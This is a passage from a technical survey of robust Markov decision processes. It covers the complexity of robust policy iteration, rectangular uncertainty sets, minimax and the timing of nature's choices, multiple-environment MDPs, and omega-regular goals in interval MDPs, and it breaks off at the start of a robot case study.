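where $d$ is a distribution over actions and $\mathcal{U}_s$ contains the joint choices available to nature in state $s$. If each $\mathcal{U}_s$ is convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members, some stationary policy is robust. Grand-Clément relates sa-rectangular sets to games in which both players see everything that has happened, and s-rectangular sets to games with simultaneous moves.

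For general sets, which may fall outside these two classes, computing the worst-case value is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013). A small construction shows why. Take a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, each with three parts, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and let nature choose a probability $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The system draws a clause at random and tests its three parts in three successive states. It reaches the goal only if all three turn out false, which for the example clause has probability $(1-x_1)\,x_2\,(1-x_3)$.

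If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, nature can use it to make the goal probability 0. If none does, the goal probability is at least $1/m$, because the expression is linear in each variable and so has a minimum where all of them are 0 or 1. Finding the worst model therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. The controller has no choices in this system, so even evaluating a given policy is hard. The difficulty comes from variables that occur in several clauses, and therefore in several states. Parameter lifting lets such a variable take a different value in each state, which gives a valid lower bound, but here that bound is always 0.

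### Exact answers in polynomial time

Several results from 2026 concern the number of steps needed for an exact answer. A polynomial-time algorithm may take longer when the input numbers have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model, such as the number of states and actions. Ye showed in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs if the discount factor is fixed in advance. Most of the 2026 results extend this to robust MDPs with sa-rectangular sets, again for a fixed discount factor.

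Ye's argument carries over almost unchanged to the outer loop of robust policy iteration. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) defines the gap of an action as the value a state loses if the controller takes that action once and plays optimally afterwards, against nature's best replies. If $g$ is the largest gap among the actions a policy uses, the policy's error is at least $g$ and at most $g/(1-\gamma)$. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Let $T$ be the smallest number of rounds with $\gamma^T<(1-\gamma)/2$. After $T$ rounds the error is below $g/2$, so no later policy can use the action with gap $g$ in the same state, because its error would then be at least $g$. Every $T$ rounds therefore permanently eliminate at least one action.

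With $\gamma=0.9$, $T$ is 29. A problem with 100 states and four actions in each has 300 actions to eliminate, so the procedure ends within 8,700 rounds. At $\gamma=0.99$, $T$ rises to 528, so the bound depends heavily on holding the discount factor fixed.

Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, prove a bound of this kind for every compact uncertainty set, provided that a separate procedure evaluates policies exactly. That leaves policy evaluation, for which the elimination argument gives no useful bound. Nature chooses among infinitely many distributions, and even if it is restricted to the set's corners, there may be exponentially many of them.

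For sets described by linear inequalities, Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, evaluate a policy with one linear programme. It looks for the largest values that satisfy

$$V(s)\;\le\;r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\qquad\text{for every } p\in\Delta(s,\pi(s)).$$

Linear-programming duality replaces these infinitely many constraints with a small number. If $m$ inequalities describe each set, the programme needs at most $m+1$ variables and $2m+1$ constraints per state. Policy iteration is then polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but it is not known to be strongly polynomial, because no strongly polynomial method for linear programming is known.

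In January, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, proved a strongly polynomial bound on the running time of policy iteration when the transition probabilities lie in intervals around an estimate. The intervals for each action must have equal width, but the width can differ between actions. They note that a 2021 paper had already claimed a polynomial bound because such MDPs reduce to stochastic games. But the known reduction gives nature one move for each corner of the set of allowed probabilities, so the game may be exponentially larger than the MDP. Their proof relies on a theorem about sums and differences of a finite set of numbers. Shortly afterwards, Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, independently proved a stronger version of that theorem.

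Zhong and Ye extended the result to arbitrary intervals in October. The ordering algorithm depends only on the ranking of the successors, so the error remaining after each round comes from pairs of states that the current estimates put in the wrong order. This error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest such mistake, measured as the difference between the two states' true values under the policy. The differences among $S$ numbers fall into at most $2S-3$ size classes, each running from one power of two to the next. Every $T$ rounds, the largest mistake moves into a lower class or disappears. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$, nature finds the exact worst model within 5,715 rounds.

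The same approach works for $L_1$ balls and, with weaker bounds, for weighted $L_1$ balls and Wasserstein balls. In a weighted $L_1$ ball, changes to some probabilities count more than changes to others. In a Wasserstein ball, a shift in probability counts more the farther the probability moves, which suits a robot that is more likely to miss its target square by one than by ten.

The Euclidean distance behaves differently. Away from the edges of the probability range, the worst expectation within distance $\delta$ of an estimate $\hat p$ is

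$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')\;-\;\delta\,\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(V(s')-\bar V\big)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the plain average of the successors' values. For the values 10, 6 and 1 and $\delta=0.1$, the loss is $\sqrt{366}/30$, or about 0.64. A system with many such states adds up many square roots, and comparing its value with a threshold means deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. This innocent-looking question has been open since 1976, and nobody has shown even that it belongs to NP. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy exactly is at least this hard, and that for the norm $L_p$ with any whole number $p>1$ it is at least as hard as the same question about $p$-th roots. Planners who are content with an approximation need not worry, since value iteration still converges at the usual rate.

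The table gives the bounds for $S$ states and $A$ state-action pairs. The bounds on operation counts assume known rewards and omit constant factors.

| Uncertainty set | Discount factor | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals or $L_1$ balls | Fixed | $(A-S+1)(S^4+AS)$ operations | Zhong and Ye |
| Weighted $L_1$ or Wasserstein balls | Fixed | $(A-S+1)(S^7+AS\log S)$ operations | Zhong and Ye |
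| Linear inequalities, sa-rectangular | Fixed | Polynomial time | Suilen and Pérez |
| Linear inequalities, sa-rectangular | Part of the input | In NP | Suilen and Pérez |
| Linear inequalities, s-rectangular | Part of the input | Solvable with polynomial memory | Suilen and Pérez |

The NP result holds because a robust policy serves as a certificate that the evaluation programme can check. Such a certificate is not always available for s-rectangular sets. Zhong and Ye show that an s-rectangular problem with rational data can have a unique robust policy whose probabilities are irrational.

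In practice, policy iteration seems to need far fewer rounds than these worst-case bounds allow. Asadi and colleagues ran it in exact fractions on models with up to 256 states, using $L_1$ and equal-width interval sets. On four standard benchmarks, including inventory management and machine replacement, the outer loop needed at most a few dozen rounds. On a chain they designed to be difficult, the number of rounds was proportional to the chain's length. All the counts were several orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit.

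### A single linear programme

An ordinary MDP can also be solved as a linear programme that minimises the sum of the values subject to $V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ for every state and action. In the robust version, this inequality has to hold only for the worst-case $p$. Both $p$ and $V$ are then unknown, so the constraint is no longer linear because it multiplies them together.

Zhong and Ye avoid this problem by writing an entire run of policy iteration as one linear programme. Each round has its own copy of the values and the policy, and the objective gives earlier rounds so much more weight that optimizing it solves the rounds in order. The solutions contain the exact worst-case value and every stationary robust policy. For a fixed discount factor, the programme has polynomial size, and it covers all sa-rectangular sets given by linear inequalities, even with uncertain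 rewards. The enormous weights probably make it unattractive for computation, but it is of theoretical interest because any advance in linear programming now carries over to robust MDPs.

Conversely, Zhong and Ye encode an arbitrary linear programme in a robust MDP with one state, one action and an uncertain reward. A strongly polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs with any uncertainty set given by linear inequalities would therefore give one for linear programming. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm is on Smale's 1998 list of open problems.

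### Measuring how alike two states are

The robust Bellman equation also turns up in a problem with no uncertainty. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states of an exact MDP behave. It compares their immediate rewards, and then compares their successors by the same metric:

$$d(s,t)\;=\;\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\min_{\lambda}\sum_{s',t'}\lambda(s',t')\,d(s',t')\Big\}.$$

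Here $\lambda$ is a coupling, a joint distribution over pairs of successors whose marginals are the transition probabilities of $s$ and $t$. Suilen and Pérez recognised this as a robust MDP whose states are pairs of original states. The controller chooses the action that maximises the difference between the two states, and nature chooses the coupling that minimises it.

Robust policy iteration can therefore compute the metric. In tests on Frozen Lake, a small grid-navigation task, with $\gamma=0.9$, policy iteration took 15 seconds on a $5\times5$ grid (625 pairs), compared with 333 seconds for value iteration with upper and lower bounds. On a $10\times10$ grid (10,000 pairs), the times were 392 and 5,298 seconds. Policy iteration needed about 7 rounds, compared with 143 for value iteration. However, each round of policy iteration solves one large linear programme, and on a $20\times20$ grid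 the first one exhausted the 32 GB of memory. Value iteration also failed on that grid because it exceeded the two-hour limit.

### What current solvers handle

Meggendorfer and colleagues built a solver for goals without discounting, including total reward and long-run average reward. Each update finds nature's worst distribution directly, using the ordering algorithm or its equivalent for other sets, so the solver avoids building the stochastic game and enumerating exponentially many corners. An earlier program that did build the game took 136 seconds on one version of a $15\times15$ Frozen Lake with uncertain transitions, and failed to finish a $100\times100$ version within 15 minutes. The new solver took less than a second on the smaller grid and 6 seconds on the larger one.

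The following times are for total reward with interval uncertainty, on a desktop with 16 GB of memory. The models firewire and brp describe communication protocols.

| Model | States | State–action pairs | Meggendorfer and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 92,144 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 90,000 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 82,944 | 60 s | 68 s |
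| brp | 217,155 | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

PRISM stops when its estimates barely change, which does not guarantee accuracy without discounting, whereas the new solver stops only when its lower and upper bounds are within $10^{-6}$ of each other. The new solver also handles $L_1$ and Euclidean balls, and it solved some models with over a million states in under a minute. IntervalMDP.jl, the package that runs on graphics processors, ran out of memory while loading each of the four models in the table. Meggendorfer and colleagues suspect that its explicit list of transitions caused this, and they draw no conclusion about its speed.

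For most of these guarantees, the solver assumes that nature can change the probabilities of an action's successors but cannot add or remove a successor. Without this assumption, a worst model may not exist. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ at each step, shuts down safely with probability $p^2$, and otherwise continues. It eventually fails with probability $1/(1+p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ approaches 0. But at $p=0$ the system never fails, so no value of $p$ maximizes the probability of failure.

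### An MDP against a game

When the transition probabilities are given as intervals, one round of value iteration takes the same amount of computation in the best case and the worst case. The two cases differ when the value must be computed exactly and the discount factor is part of the input. A linear programme of polynomial size can still compute the best-case value. It requires $V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ for every action and every distribution in the set, and duality again reduces these to a small number of constraints. Suilen and Pérez credit Puggelli and colleagues with programmes of this kind in 2013.

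No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the worst-case value in this setting. Suilen and Pérez show that such an algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs for which the best known algorithms are slightly slower than polynomial. Their translation from parity games uses discount factors that may be extremely close to 1, so it does not conflict with the results for a fixed discount factor. It produces simple interval MDPs in which every interval is [0, 1], so nature in effect picks the next state. In the best case, the designer would choose the next state too, and the problem would be to find the most rewarding route through a graph.

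## When nature chooses and what it sees

In a game, the result can depend on who moves first and on what each player sees. The order of moves has no effect on the best-case value, because the designer picks both the policy and the model. In the worst case the two players have opposite aims, so whoever moves second has the advantage of responding to the other:

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi)\;\le\;\inf_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\,\sup_{\pi} V_M(\pi).$$

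The left side is the worst-case value, where the controller commits to a policy and nature then picks the model. On the right side, nature picks the model first and the controller plans knowing it. The inequality holds for every uncertainty set, because the worst-case value never exceeds the optimal value of any model in the set.

Another rule of the game is how often nature chooses the probabilities. Under static choice it chooses them once for the whole run, and under dynamic choice it chooses them again at every step. Iyengar introduced these terms in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui drew the same distinction independently. Static choice suits a fact that is fixed but unknown, such as the reliability of a part already installed in a machine, while dynamic choice suits conditions that keep changing, such as the weather. A further rule is whether nature sees the controller's latest action before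 it chooses. This matters only if the controller randomises, because nature knows the policy and can predict any action that isn't random.

Timing can affect even the best case when several states share a parameter. The robot in the two identical corridors succeeds with probability at most 1/4 if its designer must fix $x$ once. If the designer could reset $x$ between the corridors, the robot would always succeed.

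### A repeated guessing game

In its full form, Grand-Clément's coin-toss example repeats forever. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad state. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to the bad state. The good and bad states both lead back to the start. The controller gets a reward of 1 on leaving the good state and no other reward. Let $p$ be either 0 or 1, so that one action always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad state, and let the discount factor be 0.9.

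Each round takes two steps, so rewards can arrive only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. A controller who reached the good state in every round would earn

$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.81}\approx 4.74.$$

A designer achieves this by setting $p=1$ and always taking action 1, so the best-case value is 4.74.

Now suppose nature fixes $p$ once and does not reveal it. The controller can toss a fair coin to choose the first action and then see where it leads. If it leads to the good state, the controller repeats it for ever, and otherwise switches to the other action for ever. Whichever value $p$ has, this policy succeeds with probability 1/2 in the first round and with certainty in every later one. It guarantees

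$$0.9\left(\frac12+\frac{0.81}{1-0.81}\right)\approx 4.29.$$

No policy can guarantee a value above 4.29. Each action works for one value of $p$ and fails for the other, so every policy's probability of success in the first round, averaged over the two models, is exactly 1/2. At best, the policy is certain to succeed in every later round. Its average value over the two models is therefore at most 4.29, and its value in the worse model cannot exceed that average.

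The controller needs memory to achieve this. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability $x$ succeeds in each round with probability $x$ if $p=1$ and $1-x$ if $p=0$. Its guarantee is highest at $x=1/2$, where it equals half of 4.74, or 2.37.

If nature picks $p$ again in every round without seeing the action, the controller can't learn anything useful from past rounds. Nature can set $p$ against whichever action the policy is more likely to take, so the probability of success in a round is at most 1/2. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss in every round achieves 1/2 whatever nature does, and the worst-case value is 2.37. The policy that learns from the first round guarantees only 0.45, its expected value from that round, because it repeats a single action from the second round on and nature can make that action fail every time.

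Finally, suppose nature also sees the action before picking $p$. It sets $p=0$ after action 1 and $p=1$ after action 2. The controller then always lands in the bad state and earns 0.

The order of moves matters too. If nature fixes $p$ once and the controller learns it before choosing a policy, the controller earns 4.74 in either model. That is 0.45 more than the worst-case value of 4.29, because the controller no longer has to guess in the first round.

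If $p$ can instead take any value between 0 and 1, nature can fix $p=1/2$, which makes both actions succeed half the time. Then neither learning from past rounds nor knowing $p$ helps.

| Rules | $p$ is 0 or 1 | $p$ is anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses $p$ | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Nature fixes $p$ once, and the controller knows it | 4.74 | 2.37 |
| Nature fixes $p$ once, and the controller does not know it | 4.29 | 2.37 |
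| Nature picks $p$ every round without seeing the action | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Nature picks $p$ every round after seeing the action | 0 | 0 |

### When the order of moves makes no difference

In the right-hand column, knowing $p$ in advance does not help the controller. Grand-Clément proves that this is true in general for discounted rewards if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, convex and compact (for sets of probabilities, compact just means closed):

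$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}} V_M(\pi)\;=\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\,\max_{\pi} V_M(\pi).$$

This does not follow directly from the standard minimax theorems, which require a value that is concave in the policy and convex in the model. The discounted value need not be either, but the theorems do apply to a single step. Let $V$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets. In each state, the expected reward plus the discounted $V$ is linear in the controller's distribution over actions and linear in nature's probabilities, so a minimax theorem gives a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating. As in the sa-rectangular case, the controller's choices form a policy that guarantees $V$, and nature's choices form a model in which no policy achieves more than $V$. S-rectangularity ensures that this model belongs to the set. In the guessing game with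 $p$ between 0 and 1, the pair is a fair coin for the controller and $p=1/2$ for nature.

With an sa-rectangular set, nature gains nothing by waiting to see the policy, even if the set is not convex. Nature can find the worst distribution for each action separately, and this distribution stays the same however the controller mixes the actions.

Convexity without rectangularity is not enough. Suppose the controller chooses once between two actions. Either action gives two tries, and one success is enough. Each try succeeds with probability $p$ under action 1 and $1-p$ under action 2. Nature fixes a single $p$ between 0 and 1 for both tries.

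If nature moves first, its best choice is $p=1/2$, and the controller succeeds with probability 3/4. If the controller moves first and takes action 1 with probability $x$, nature can respond with $p=0$, which makes the success probability $1-x$, or with $p=1$, which makes it $x$. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 1/2. Choosing the action with a fair coin guarantees 1/2, because the success probability is then $\tfrac12+p(1-p)$. This set of models is convex, but it is not s-rectangular because the same parameter governs two successive states.

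### Choosing once or at every step

Rectangularity also explains why static and dynamic choice often give the same value. When the policy is fixed and stationary, nature's problem is itself an MDP with a stationary solution, so nature loses nothing by making the same choice on every visit to a state. If the set is s-rectangular, these choices together form one model in the set, so a static nature could have picked them. Every stationary policy therefore has the same guarantee under both kinds of choice.

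The worst-case values are also equal if some stationary policy is robust against a static nature. Such a policy exists for convex, compact s-rectangular sets and for all compact sa-rectangular sets, which Iyengar's original result covered. Equality is not guaranteed for goals that require the controller to keep track of its progress, since the worst probabilities in a state may then differ between stages. The guessing game with $p$ equal to 0 or 1 is s-rectangular, but its worst-case values are 4.29 and 2.37 because the best policy against a static nature has to remember the first round.

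Without s-rectangularity the difference can be extreme. Grand-Clément describes a system with two states and no choices for the controller, which earns 1 whenever the system stays where it is. Nature picks the probability $\lambda$ that the next state is the first one, and the same $\lambda$ applies in both states. A dynamic nature alternates between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so the system moves at every step and the controller earns nothing. A static nature has to use one $\lambda$ throughout. From the first state, with a discount factor of 0.9, the value is

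$$\lambda+9\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big),$$

and nature can reduce this only to about 4.99, at $\lambda=17/36$.

A dynamic nature that sees the current state can, in effect, ignore any link between different states. Grand-Clément shows that it can limit the controller to what the best stationary policy guarantees over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original. If nature also sees the action, it can ignore links between actions too, and the same result holds with the smallest sa-rectangular set. In both cases, some stationary policy is always robust if the original set is compact. A controller who treats the probabilities as changeable therefore gets an easier planning problem but often a lower guarantee.

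Suilen and colleagues point out that work on s-rectangular sets often assumes, without saying so, that nature cannot see the latest action. In their example, two actions share a probability that nature can set anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. High values are bad for one action and low values for the other. If nature sees the action, it picks the extreme that is worse for that action, and the expected reward is 55. If it cannot, its best choice is 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 75 for both actions.

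Nature may also have to choose before it sees the current state. If the set is s-rectangular, this changes nothing, because nature can prepare a separate choice for every state. For other sets, nature has to act on its beliefs about the current state, and the controller may need a policy that changes over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the run starts in one of two states with equal probability. All transitions are deterministic, so nature is unsure of the state only at the first step. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 5/8 at first and 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees 5/16. A stationary policy can guarantee at most 3/10.

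### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation minimizes separately for each state, which can give the wrong answer when states share a parameter. Suppose a run lasts one step and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. It succeeds with probability $p$ from A and $1-p$ from B. The overall probability of success is 1/2 for every $p$, but the Bellman equation uses $p=0$ in A and $p=1$ in B and returns 0.

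*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that only rectangular sets avoid this problem in general in policy evaluation. For the worst-case value, Grand-Clément proves that a compact, convex set must be s-rectangular if the Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions.

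The proofs use a condition called simultaneous solvability, which requires that, for any costs attached to the transitions, one model in the set minimises the expected cost in every state at once. The example with states A and B fails this condition because no single $p$ minimises the probability of success in both.

Without the restriction to convex sets, dynamic programming can work even when the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. Suppose a system has two states and one action, and nature chooses the probability of moving to the first state from each state. The allowed pairs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and (1/2,1/2). This set is not rectangular, because it includes (1/2,1/2) but not (0,1/2). But (1/2,1/2) is a mixture of the other pairs and is never the only minimiser, so dynamic programming still works.

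Shared parameters also allow the controller to hedge. In another one-step example from Grand-Clément, the controller earns $1-p$ in state A. In state B it can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble worth $2p-1$, where $p$ is anywhere from 0 to 1. If the run is certain to start in B, the controller should play safe, because the gamble could lose 1. If A and B are equally likely, it should gamble half the time in B. The gamble is worth most when $p$ is high and A is worth least, so this mix raises the guaranteed expected reward from 0 to 1/4.

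The right action in B therefore depends on where else the run might have started, and no policy is robust for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément proves that s-rectangular sets are the only compact convex sets that guarantee such a policy for all rewards.

These theorems require the method to work for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. Some other sets work when the reward depends only on the current state and action. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few underlying distributions, or factors, which nature chooses independently and many states may share. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the worst choice for each factor is the one that gives the lowest expected value of the next state, and this choice is the same for every state that uses the factor. If the reward does depend on the next state, the worst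 choice may differ between states that share a factor.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that whenever dynamic programming works for a set under this restriction on rewards, some rectangular set gives the same results. They conclude that r-rectangular models, which appear to represent shared causes without losing dynamic programming, do not offer a "genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". A planner who wants the shared parameters to improve the guarantee generally has to give up dynamic programming over the original states.

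### Finite sets of models

A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of exact MDPs, called environments, that share the same states, actions and rewards but have different transition probabilities. Nature picks one environment at the start and keeps it for the whole run. The guessing game in which $p$ is either 0 or 1 has two environments. Suilen and colleagues mention robotics as an application, since a robot may be in any of several possible worlds.

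Every transition gives the controller evidence about which environment it is in, so a robust policy generally needs memory. It may also have to randomise, as the first move of the guessing game shows. If the set is s-rectangular, robust value iteration still finds the best stationary policy, but that policy may guarantee much less than one with memory, as in the guessing game.

One way to solve the problem is to treat the environment as a hidden part of the state. The result is a partially observable MDP, a model in which the controller sees only some information about the current state. This model needs a prior over the environments, whereas the worst-case problem has none. The minimax theorem connects the two. A controller can choose at random between two policies at the start, which averages their values in every environment. The achievable combinations of values therefore form a convex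 set, and for discounted rewards

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\min_{i} V_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w}\,\sup_{\pi}\,\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi),$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in environment $i$ and $w$ ranges over the priors. The worst-case value is thus what a Bayesian planner would expect under the least favourable prior. In the guessing game, this prior gives each value of $p$ probability 1/2, and the Bayesian planner expects 4.29.

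With discounting, the controller needs to remember only the early part of a run to come close to the optimum. Later rewards count for so little that any stationary policy is good enough from then on. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Grand-Clément notes that finding the worst-case value is NP-hard even with two environments.

Without discounting, the controller can gather evidence for as long as it likes. Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The controller may flip it any number of times and then has one chance to name the environment. After 101 flips, choosing the environment that favors the majority result is correct about 98% of the time. More flips bring this probability as close to 1 as desired, so the worst-case value is 1, although no policy attains it.

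Researchers therefore ask separately whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment and whether the worst-case value is 1. Suilen and colleagues report that the first question, when success means reaching a goal state, is PSPACE-complete if the number of environments is part of the input. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For partially observable MDPs in general, the same question is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

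Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) answered the second question in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. Parity objectives are a broad class of goals over infinite runs that includes reaching a goal state. Deciding whether the value is 1 is also PSPACE-complete, but takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. For values below 1, they give an algorithm that approximates the value to any accuracy but needs doubly exponential memory. No algorithm can solve these problems for partially observable MDPs in general. Multiple-environment MDPs are easier because the controller observes the state and is uncertain only about the environment, which never changes.

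## Goals over infinite runs

Discounted reward gives the most weight to the near future, and a reachability goal matters only until the run reaches its target. Many specifications instead concern an entire infinite run. For example, a delivery robot should keep returning to its charger, and a server should keep answering requests. A typical goal is "visit green states infinitely often and red states only finitely often". No finite part of a run determines whether it meets this goal, because any number of visits to green and red states may follow.

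This goal is ω-regular, which means that a finite automaton can check it by reading the run step by step. The ω-regular goals include everything that linear temporal logic, a standard specification language in verification, can express. There are two common ways to write them:

- A **Rabin pair** $(F, I)$ requires the run to visit the states in $F$ only finitely often and at least one state in $I$ infinitely often. A Rabin goal is a list of such pairs, and the run has to satisfy at least one of them. In the example, $F$ contains the red states and $I$ the green ones.
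- A **parity** goal gives each state a whole number, called its colour. The run succeeds if the highest colour it visits infinitely often is even. In the example, red states get 3, green states 2 and all others 1.

### End components

In an exact MDP, these goals depend on which states a run visits infinitely often. Under any policy, those states form an end component with probability 1. An end component is a set of states and actions such that the actions never lead out of the set and the controller can get from any state in it to any other. Conversely, a controller inside an end component can stay there and visit all its states infinitely often, for example by choosing among the component's actions at random. The best achievable probability of meeting the goal is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component that satisfies it.

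End components also explain why reachability is harder to compute without discounting. Suppose a state offers the action "steady" from the first example, which reaches the goal with probability 0.7, and an action "wait", which does nothing. Its Bellman equation is $V=\max(V,\,0.7)$. Every number from 0.7 to 1 solves this equation, so value iteration that starts from 1 stays at 1. Wu and Koutsoukos avoid this by replacing each end component that lacks the goal with a single state. Value iteration then converges in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the model.

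In an interval MDP, the end components depend on the probabilities. If the designer chooses these, Haddad and Monmege can find the largest end components without listing corner distributions:

1. Take a set of states, initially all of them.
2. Remove every action that must risk leaving the set, either because a transition out of it has a positive lower bound or because the upper bounds inside it sum to less than 1.
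3. For the remaining actions, set the upper bounds of all transitions out of the set to 0.
4. Split the set into groups of states that can still reach one another, and repeat the procedure in each group until nothing changes.

In one example, an action returns to the component with a probability between 0.5 and 1 and leaves it with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The procedure keeps this action and lowers the upper bound on the probability of leaving from 0.5 to 0. Each step only compares sums of bounds, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

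Collapsing such a component into one state is harder. The remaining actions must leave the component with positive probability, or the circular equation returns. But the smallest positive probability at a corner is hard to compute, and even deciding whether it equals one over the common denominator of the action's bounds is NP-complete. Haddad and Monmege therefore use that fraction as a lower bound, which may slow convergence but doesn't change the answer.

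### An edge that nature can delete

When a transition's probability interval includes 0, nature can delete the transition. Weininger and colleagues show this with three states: a start, a green state and a red state. From the start, the run moves to green or red, and nature can make the probability of red as high as 0.5. The controller can stay in green forever. Red has a single action, which returns to the start with some probability and otherwise stays in red. The lower bound on the return probability is 0. The goal is to visit green infinitely often and red only finitely often.

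The best-case value is 1.0, since a designer can choose a positive return probability and the run will eventually reach green. In the worst case, nature sets the return probability to 0. Red then becomes an end component, so half of the runs stay there forever and the value is 0.5.

If the lower bound is raised from 0 to 0.001, a stay in red lasts at most 1,000 steps on average, after which the run gets another chance to reach green. Since each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2, a run has at most one stay in red on average. The run therefore reaches green with probability 1 in every model, so the worst-case value rises to 1.0 and the gap disappears. A lower bound of one in a billion would have the same effect.

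This makes the lower end of an interval unusually important when the bounds come from data. A planner who has never seen the run leave red normally has a lower bound of 0. Seeing it leave once proves that the true probability is positive, even if its size remains uncertain.

Some methods avoid the problem by assumption. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends interval models to several players who move at the same time. It requires each transition either to be impossible or to have a positive lower bound, so all models have the same edges. This makes the computation tractable, but the planner has to know which transitions are possible. Entering a lower bound of 0.001 for a transition that may be impossible, just to satisfy a solver, would turn a guarantee of 0.5 into a false guarantee of 1.0.

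### Chains without a controller

*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) solved the problem for systems with only one action in each state. In these systems, nature alone decides whether each transition with a lower bound of 0 is present. Twenty such transitions give about a million possible graphs, so checking them one by one is impractical.

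The lower bound on the probability of success depends on the sets of states in which nature can trap the run and make it fail. If nature can do this in each of two sets, it can also do it in their union. There is therefore a largest such set, and the lower bound is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching it.

Good sets do not always combine in this way when the goal has more than one Rabin pair. Suppose a middle state leads to a left state or a right state, both of which lead back to it, and the goal is to visit exactly one of left and right infinitely often. Always going left succeeds, and so does always going right, but a chain that keeps visiting both fails. For such goals, Dutreix and Coogan bound the complement, which is the goal of failing the original goal $\varphi$:

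$$\sup_{M}\Pr\nolimits_M(\varphi)\;=\;1-\inf_{M}\Pr\nolimits_M(\neg\varphi).$$

A procedure for one bound thus gives the other. With a controller, this no longer works, because the worst-case value becomes

$$\sup_{\pi}\inf_{M}\Pr\nolimits_M^{\pi}(\varphi)\;=\;1-\inf_{\pi}\sup_{M}\Pr\nolimits_M^{\pi}(\neg\varphi).$$

On the right, the controller minimizes the probability of failure while nature maximizes it. A best-case procedure for $\neg\varphi$ would have both maximize it. In the steady/variable example, the highest probability of failure they can reach together is 0.4, from "variable" at $p=0.6$. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.6, which is what the worst policy guarantees, whereas the worst-case value is 0.7.

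### Adding a controller

Weininger and colleagues use the same stochastic game as for discounted reward, in which nature chooses a corner distribution after each action. The game's value is the best-case value if nature cooperates with the controller and the worst-case value if nature opposes it.

In the best case, the game is again just a larger MDP, and a shortcut avoids building it:

1. For each Rabin pair $(F, I)$, make the states in $F$ absorbing, so that a run that enters one never leaves.
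2. Find the largest end components with Haddad and Monmege's procedure, and mark those that contain a state in $I$.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching any marked component, over all policies and all models.

In the three-state example, red becomes absorbing. Green is a marked component where the controller can stay forever, and the designer can reach it with probability 1. The first two steps run once per Rabin pair. Each of them takes polynomial time, and so does the last step, so the whole best-case computation is polynomial.

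No such shortcut applies directly to the worst case. For reachability, the ordering algorithm finds nature's worst corner by ranking the successors by value. In an end component, nature must choose which edges to delete, and the ranking does not help with that choice because all the states may have the same value. Weininger and colleagues therefore build the full game, whose size can be exponential in that of the interval MDP. Their solution method can take time exponential in the size of the game.

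### A robot on six squares

Weininger and colleagues adapt a case study from Dutreix and Coogan, in which a robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. The robot starts at the top left, and the target is at the top right. The top middle square is green, the bottom middle square is white, and the two bottom corners are red. An unknown force pulls the robot towards the red squares.

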